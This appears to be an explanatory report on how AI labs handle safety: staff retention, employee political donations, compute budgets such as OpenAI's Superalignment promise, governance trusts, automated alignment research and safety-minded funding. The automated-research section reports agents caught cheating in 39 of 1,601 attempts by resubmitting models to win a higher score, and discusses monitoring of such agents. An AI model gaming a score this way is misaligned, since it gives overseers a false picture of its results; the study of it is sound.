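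Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees because he thought it would be unfair to colleagues who were just as good. His policy doesn't seem to have badly damaged Anthropic's recruiting. In July 2025, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* reported that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted. Some of them may have turned down more money elsewhere, and others may have expected Anthropic's shares to be worth more than a larger salary at Meta.

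Keeping the new recruits was harder for Meta. Axios reports that several soon left, some for OpenAI. In September 2026 Andrew Tulloch, one of Meta's most highly paid researchers, was also leaving. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that his reason for leaving was unclear, so his case doesn't show that a disagreement about values outweighed Meta's money.

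News coverage probably makes Meta's retention look worse than it is, because reporters rarely write about researchers who stay. Before the recruiting drive, Meta kept 64% of new employees for two years, which means it lost about 20% a year. If it had hired 50 famous researchers in 2025 and they had left at the same rate, about ten would have gone within a year, enough for a news story almost every month.

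Some of the evidence in Meta's favour is weak too. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left. But the data covered engineers across the whole company in the year to August 2025, so most of it predates the new laboratory. A fairer test would compare how long Meta's star recruits stayed at Meta with how long similar people who turned Meta down stayed in their jobs.

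Thinking Machines had trouble keeping people as well, even though it was well funded. Four of its co-founders left in the year to summer 2026. AI researchers change jobs for ordinary personal reasons too, although outsiders tend to look for a disagreement about the future of humanity. Lilian Weng, one of the four, said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to study how AI systems could help improve future ones.

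### Principles in surveys and at work

Zhang and colleagues also asked 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML about their own views, and 68% said that AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority than it did. Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% would speak out publicly. They objected much less to other military work. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

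These answers show widespread concern but are a poor guide to how many people would leave. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and the 31% includes both. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the very large pay offers of recent years, which means many respondents would now have more to lose by leaving.

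In 2018 over 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse images. Signing a petition is closer to speaking out than to resigning. In July 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, publicly resigned over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. Resignations like his may be rare because few people feel strongly enough, or because those who do would rather try to change the company from within.

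### Staying and funding the other side

Political donations, unlike survey answers, cost employees money, and employees can make them without leaving their lab. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a network that campaigns for light regulation. By contrast, seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules for frontier labs, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

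A few donors provided most of this money. Mission Local, the news site that published Pho and Waldron's analysis of federal filings, found that two OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance $205,000 by June 2026. Another employee gave $200,000 to a different committee supporting Alex Bores, the New York candidate whom Leading the Future tried to defeat. Sixteen employees also gave Bores a total of $86,000 directly.

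At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employees who donated supported the same side. Public First, the rival network to Leading the Future, received $1 million from Amodei and a total of $2.2 million from five employees. One of the five was Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety two years earlier. Forty-five Anthropic employees also gave a total of $254,000 directly to Bores.

The donors are too few to represent opinion at either company, and Anthropic's employees may have given more because their shares had made them richer, not because they cared more. But the donations from OpenAI employees show disagreement that job moves miss. These employees disagreed with the company's president about regulation strongly enough to give six-figure sums, yet researchers studying departures would have counted them as satisfied.

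Staff who stay can also pressure their employer directly, especially if they are hard to replace. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal messages showing that OpenAI employees did this over Brockman's donations. At the end of September 2026 the New York Times reported that Brockman would not give Leading the Future the rest of the money he had promised. OpenAI says that its employees donate as individuals and that the company has never given money to a super PAC.

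Three weeks after Brockman changed his mind, Leading the Future was still spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI, while OpenAI's executives were publicly asking for federal safety rules, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026).

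## How companies divide computing power and staff between safety and products

Frontier labs use computing power in two main ways. Inference means running a finished model to answer customers. Research and development (R&D) covers the final training run that produces a new model and the experiments that lead up to it. Safety research is a kind of R&D, so it competes for computing power with both paying customers and work on more capable models.

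Chips that run safety experiments can't serve paying customers at the same time. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 on $2.7 billion of inference compute, or about $1.67 per dollar of compute. At that rate, moving $100 million of compute from customers to safety experiments would cost $167 million in sales. The cost would be lower if some chips were idle, and higher if disappointed customers left for good.

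### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also need chips for other businesses, such as recommending advertisements.

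Estimates of how companies divide their compute are scarcer. These come from Epoch AI's figures:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | About $1.8bn | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8bn | About $8bn | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

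The share of a company's compute spending that goes to R&D is weak evidence of its values. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, probably have high shares because they had few customers to serve. OpenAI's share fell as its products became more popular, even though its spending on R&D compute rose by more than half.

Most R&D compute doesn't go to the training runs that produce new models. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Some of it went to safety research, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much, and none of the five labs appears to publish a figure. Spending on safety staff is just as unclear. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's total staff costs from its other expenses, so it could not isolate the cost of safety staff either.

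The closest available figure to a published split covers only monitoring. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate, monitoring uses about a sixth of the combined total. That is a substantial share, but it goes to watching current systems rather than to research on how to control future ones.

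### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI once said how much computing power it would give to safety research. In July 2023, it set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike to try to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

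The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023 and not of what it would have later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 was equivalent to 103,000 H100s. A fifth of that is about 20,600, which soon became a small part of the company's total:

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity in H100 equivalents | 20,600 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
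| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

This is only a rough guide to the size of the promise. OpenAI had fewer chips in July 2023 than in December, but "secured" could have included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team also never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last.

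OpenAI also did not promise all of the compute to the Superalignment team. It dedicated the 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore argue that work elsewhere in the company counted, and that it had until July 2027 to deliver. But someone who joined the team because of the announcement could reasonably have expected it to get most of the compute.

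### Refused requests and the board crisis

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets quarterly, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings. According to these sources, managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it had to drop more ambitious ideas.

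Every team in a lab probably wants more chips than it gets, so the refusals alone don't show that OpenAI treated safety worse than other research. To show that, we would need to know how often managers refused other teams. The total computing power the safety team received is stronger evidence, because all of Kahn's sources agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

Five of them said the shortage got worse after the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. He publicly regretted his part when the staff rebelled, but he lost his board seat and never came back to work. The team had lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, though the two accounts could both be true if the crisis made it worse.

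In The Atlantic that November, the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described the dismissal as the climax of a struggle inside OpenAI between a group that wanted to bring products to the public quickly and another that feared AI could destroy humanity. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The two explanations are compatible, because a board member who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason than most to worry about a chief executive's candour. But the review is a reason not to treat the crisis as simply a conflict between safety and speed.

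Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the promise. In a public reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize rigorous testing of models under development over theories about controlling future ones. That research strategy is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't get its chips, particularly since Superalignment's own plan relied heavily on experiments.

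### How labs organise safety work now

OpenAI now divides responsibility for safety among several bodies. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit that controls the company has a Safety and Security Committee, which can overrule a decision to release a model.

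Outsiders can't easily tell how many people work on safety. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check either account without published staff numbers.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They will examine the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. Embedded assessors could learn much more than outsiders who only test finished models, but the announced subjects don't include how much compute safety teams get.

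Anthropic also plans to accept embedded evaluators but won't slow its development unilaterally, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, though, so it may be a poor guide to what happens in the laboratory.

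At DeepMind and Meta, the parent company decides how much computing power its AI lab gets, and the lab then divides that among its teams, including the safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from other companies, so they don't need a parent company to approve it, but they have to earn or raise the money to pay for it.

### Whether a board or trust can protect a safety budget

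In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board already had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and a co-leader of the Superalignment team sat on the board, but the team still did not get its chips. Dismissal was the board's main power, and it was so drastic that staff and investors united against it. It was little use for settling a dispute over a quarterly budget.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

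Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a director of the foundation since September 2026, can observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

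Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the company's seven founders can fill the other three. The founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

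The trust's majority is less secure than it looks, because the board can contest changes to one of the trust's four seats. If the trust wants to appoint a new person to that seat, or remove the current one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees (凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage). The founders could therefore have four of the seven votes, from their own three directors and the one whom employees protect. This is probably why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

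One of the trust's seats was also empty in October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that under the company's rules before the listing, Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive. The trust's directors could not outvote the others until the seat was filled.

Investors had a further safeguard against the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The required majority was set to rise as the technology became more powerful. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how hard such a change would be now.

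None of these arrangements sets a minimum for safety research. The duty to consider a public purpose protects directors from investor lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't require them to put safety first. Frequent commercial pressures may also matter more than rarely used powers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for compute at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue is growing quickly, but trustees who wanted to move a large share of the chips away from customers would have to consider how to pay for the compute.

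A lab could make a more precise promise than OpenAI did in 2023. It could commit at least 10% of its R&D compute to safety research every quarter, publish a definition of safety research, and let an outside auditor check that it kept the promise. Managers could still label product work as safety, but they would have less room for interpretation.

### Agents in place of researchers

Compute matters more to safety teams as AI takes over some of their work. Superalignment's goal in 2023 was to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of that idea with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

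They chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and revealing private information. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small open model, ran the training for about half an hour on one chip, and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark like this:

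Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is calculated by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. A method that closed half the gap on each of two benchmarks would score 0.5, but one that closed the whole gap on the first and none on the second would score zero, even though the ordinary average is 0.5 in both cases. This stopped the agents from improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

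The best methods reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

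The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost $128, less than one hour of a researcher's pay. These figures exclude the chips for the experiments, but at these rates $300,000 would pay for either 2,000 hours of one researcher's work or eight agents running day and night for a year. A manager who refuses a safety team's request for chips may now be denying it extra research labor as well as experiments.

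In a further test, a less capable Claude model spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured just the ten failures, so this doesn't show that a small dataset could replace the full process.

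A monitoring system caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

### Research that is hard to score

AI agents can try hundreds of methods when a benchmark shows which ones work. Much safety research has no such benchmark, so someone has to judge whether a project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make this judgment by asking them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

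With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. It scored higher, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think models may give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question and too little to whether the research is worthwhile.

The human score also needs careful interpretation, because the test kept only pairs on which researchers felt confident and saw a large difference in quality. Researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time before discussing them. Discussion and filtering for confidence raised agreement to 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

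Poor judgement in safety research could be more dangerous than slow progress. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A company might then release a dangerous model because it believed the research showed the model was safe. More chips would produce more of this research, but checking it would still take time from experienced people, who cost far more than $4 an hour and often disagree.

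## Has safety-minded money slowed AI development or sped it up?

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI have funded, invested in or worked for the companies that build it. Their defenders say this made the leading companies more careful. Critics say it gave money, talented staff and a reputation for responsibility to companies that are now racing one another, as the donors feared.

Both could be right, because a donor can make a company more careful and also help it move faster. The overall effect on the risk of catastrophe would be:

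Net fall in risk = risk removed by safer practices − (months of preparation lost × risk that each month would have removed)

Suppose a safety-minded lab makes dangerous AI arrive three months sooner, and each lost month of preparation would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The lab must then lower that chance by more than 0.3 points in other ways to do more good than harm. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the dispute is mostly about what would have happened without the donors.

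### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy received no shares. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw the organisation's work on safety and governance.

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could also spend on making its models more capable. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the partnership was a more important reason for the grant than what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy's Holden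 Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage research on alignment and future policy problems.

The prediction about OpenAI's importance was right, but this doesn't show that the grant was a good idea, because the more important OpenAI became, the more harm the grant could have done by speeding it up.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, the real benefit was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. This is awkward for defenders of the grant, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more likely it wanted the endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

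People still disagree about whether the money mattered. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion among effective altruists, a participant who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky was almost certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. The participant thought it would probably have raised its next round sooner or received more from its other donors. On this account, the grant may even have slightly delayed OpenAI's creation of a for-profit company, which happened in 2019.

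Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. On those invented numbers, the value of 30 extra draws depends on how many OpenAI could already afford:

| Money OpenAI already had | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
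| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 points |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 points |
| $500 million | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.2 points |

OpenAI's founding donors had spoken of donating up to $1 billion, which would have made the grant almost irrelevant. But OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, so the middle row is closer to its real position. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI research company, rejected the analogy because investors also respond to a good story and to smaller successes. OpenAI might therefore have found another $30 million without a breakthrough.

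The benefits are just as hard to establish. Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, according to the same discussion, but nobody can say which decisions would have been different without him. He had left the board by 2023, when OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team and then failed to deliver it.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships probably helped the partnership, but they also made it harder for Karnofsky to judge OpenAI as an outsider would.

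### Early money for Anthropic

When the Amodeis left to found Anthropic, safety-minded donors invested in the company. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million.

Defenders of the investments assume that founders with such strong records would have raised the money anyway, perhaps from venture capitalists who cared less about safety. Other start-ups founded by former OpenAI staff have had little trouble finding investors, but the best-known ones raised their money after ChatGPT had shown how popular AI products could be. In 2021 Anthropic had no product, and investors had less reason to expect one to succeed. Critics therefore assume that Anthropic would have started more slowly without the donors, whose approval also reassured safety researchers considering jobs there.

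Anthropic had a working version of its Claude model in 2022 but showed some restraint by not releasing it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's caution had delayed this kind of product only until a competitor released one.

### Training models with human feedback

Safety research can also speed up AI when it produces something companies can sell. The most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in June 2017. They wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, such as doing a good backflip. A simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 human judgements.

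For a chatbot, the method works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score.
3. Further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model's scores are meant to predict people's choices:

Chance that a person prefers answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

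If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%.

In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT used the same method later that year, and RLHF became standard for chatbots. A technique that began partly as safety research had made language models much easier to sell, and ChatGPT's success set off a surge of investment.

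How much this sped up AI depends on how soon someone else would have found a substitute. Companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions, and simply training a model on good examples achieves part of the same result. Christiano has argued that the effect was modest, and that holding the method back might have led to a more sudden jump later. This is plausible, but even a year's delay would have given safety researchers more time to prepare.

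RLHF had a real but limited safety benefit. It makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but it rewards whatever people approve of, including flattery and convincing mistakes. It also works less well when people can't judge the answers, the situation safety researchers worry about most.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says parts of the safety community have been too strict about avoiding work that might speed up AI, but sees arguments on both sides. A funder could compare how much a project would help safety with how much it would help products, and ask how soon a company would do the work anyway. RLHF would have been hard to judge this way in 2017, because nobody knew how well it would suit chatbots.

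### Joining a company you think is dangerous

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of AI. He left in October 2025 to help Anthropic write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, despite his pessimism about the industry. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and would support a global agreement to hold it back.

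Carlsmith joined anyway because he thinks frontier labs are better placed than anyone else to test safety methods on the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation from a position of authority. He expects these benefits to outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without the company. He acknowledges that this comparison must account for what Anthropic's employees would otherwise be doing. If many of them would be doing safety research elsewhere, Anthropic's safety work adds less than it seems to.

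He also thinks a good person can sometimes do good at a harmful company. By default, a new employee makes the company better at whatever it already does, but someone who works on preventing harm might still improve the outcome.

Some people argue that those who want to restrain AI companies should work outside them, because the companies have an incentive to resist. Carlsmith replies that somebody also has to learn how to make the systems safe, or a pause would achieve little. He gives more weight to the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, which could encourage groupthink and leave other organisations short of talent, and he admits that he is adding to the problem.

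A job at a lab can also limit what someone says in public. Carlsmith negotiated an agreement with Anthropic that he needs its approval for writing about his work there, but not for his other writing about AI. He recognises that social pressure could still influence him, and says he would leave if he could no longer write what he wanted.

Commenters on Carlsmith's post were especially concerned about his shares in Anthropic. One asked why someone who helps evaluate Claude should lose money if the evaluation finds it unsafe. An employee with $5 million in shares, for example, would lose $500,000 by recommending a delay that reduced the share price by 10%. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions and other pressures, such as their social environment, mattered more. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences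 them.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to keep the shares for now. He wanted money for donations, his family's security and his own freedom. Companies could remove the conflict by paying safety staff entirely in cash. But unless they raised salaries to compensate, researchers who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to choose capabilities work instead.

Another commenter asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith thinks that time may come, but isn't confident that the company would drop out. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has said that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act. His position is sensible, but it gives outsiders no fixed standard for judging whether the company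 has gone too far.

The case for joining a lab is therefore strongest for research that needs the lab's models and stays useful whatever the company does, such as a published safety method. The case is weaker when it relies on the company giving up a large profit, and Carlsmith himself is wary of such arguments.

### How AI profits fund AI safety

The donors' early support has created a loop. Safety-minded people helped start AI companies, the companies became extremely valuable, and their owners now plan to give away much of that wealth. Some of the money will pay for safety research, and some of the researchers trained with it will go to work for the same companies.

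Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth more than either the founders' pledge or the planned fund's shares.

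| Source of money | Approximate value | Basis of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112bn | Price at the November 2026 listing |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75bn | 5% of $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130bn | Valuation at OpenAI's 2025 restructuring |

Anthropic's fund could grow faster than the company. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can add another 2% of the shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company grew by 50% to $2.25 trillion, the fund's stake could rise from 5% to 7%. Its value would then have grown by 110%, from $75 billion to about $158 billion.

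Employees have their own incentive to give. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post said the company gives $3 for every $1 that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their shares, and $1 for every $1 that later employees donate, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could donate $5 million and produce $20 million for charity, while a later employee with the same amount could donate $2.5 million and produce $5 million. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part.

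*From Carnegie to Claude* (AFP, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, roughly a fifth of the company's shares will go to public benefit. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the listing price. If donors spent 1% of that amount on AI safety each year, the field would receive $3 billion, well above the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from all philanthropies in 2026.

Much of the money may go to other causes. Anthropic says it will keep its safety research inside the company, and the only specific problem it suggests for the fund is AI's effect on workers. Coefficient and Good Ventures (the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna) are already spending more on global health, partly because they expect much more money to become available for it. They have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026–2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments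 to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

The OpenAI Foundation has also been slow to fund safety. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber attacks. That is about 0.1% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. By November it had not published a list of the grants or opened applications for AI safety funding, according to Manifund.

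Charities can't rely on the Anthropic money yet either. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price could fall before then. If it halved, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion. A fall caused by slower AI progress might matter less, because the danger would also be less urgent. But an AI disaster or a strict new law could also lower the price, and safety groups might need money most at such a time.

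### Trying to remove the conflict of interest

If a charity expects $10 million in Anthropic shares and campaigns for a law that would reduce their price by 20%, it would lose $2 million if the law passed. Its financial interest could also favour regulation if, as David Sacks suspects, strict rules would help Anthropic. In either case, outsiders have a reason to doubt the charity's advice.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will be separate from the company but not independent of it, because Anthropic will wholly own it as a limited liability company. Unlike a private foundation, the fund won't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations and says it will report on the fund's work, but the company will decide who gets the money and how much to disclose.

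Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that philanthropy can help create safeguards faster than government can, and said of the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves" (Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). But The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same few companies, whether founders, employees or the companies themselves give it.

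Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit from it. They haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it funds work on AI policy.

In October 2026 Coefficient adopted a clearer rule for its own investments. It expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027 in some AI and biosecurity companies, because important safety work happens there. By default, it will give any shares it receives to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). If Coefficient then supports a law that lowers those companies' value, neither it nor Good Ventures will lose money on the shares.

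The separation isn't quite complete, because Coefficient already gives a lot to fight malaria. If the charity received $100 million from the shares, Coefficient could cut its own malaria grants by $100 million and spend the money on something else, so it would still benefit from the investment. There is no sign that it plans to do this, since it is increasing its malaria funding. But a promise not to reduce its other grants in response would make the rule more convincing.

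The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem more directly by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also refuses money from governments and political parties active in AI policy. These rules protect its independence but exclude many of the people most likely to fund AI safety on a large scale. Its donors may still own AI shares through ordinary investment funds, but a typical investor has much less to lose from a strict AI law than an Anthropic employee does.

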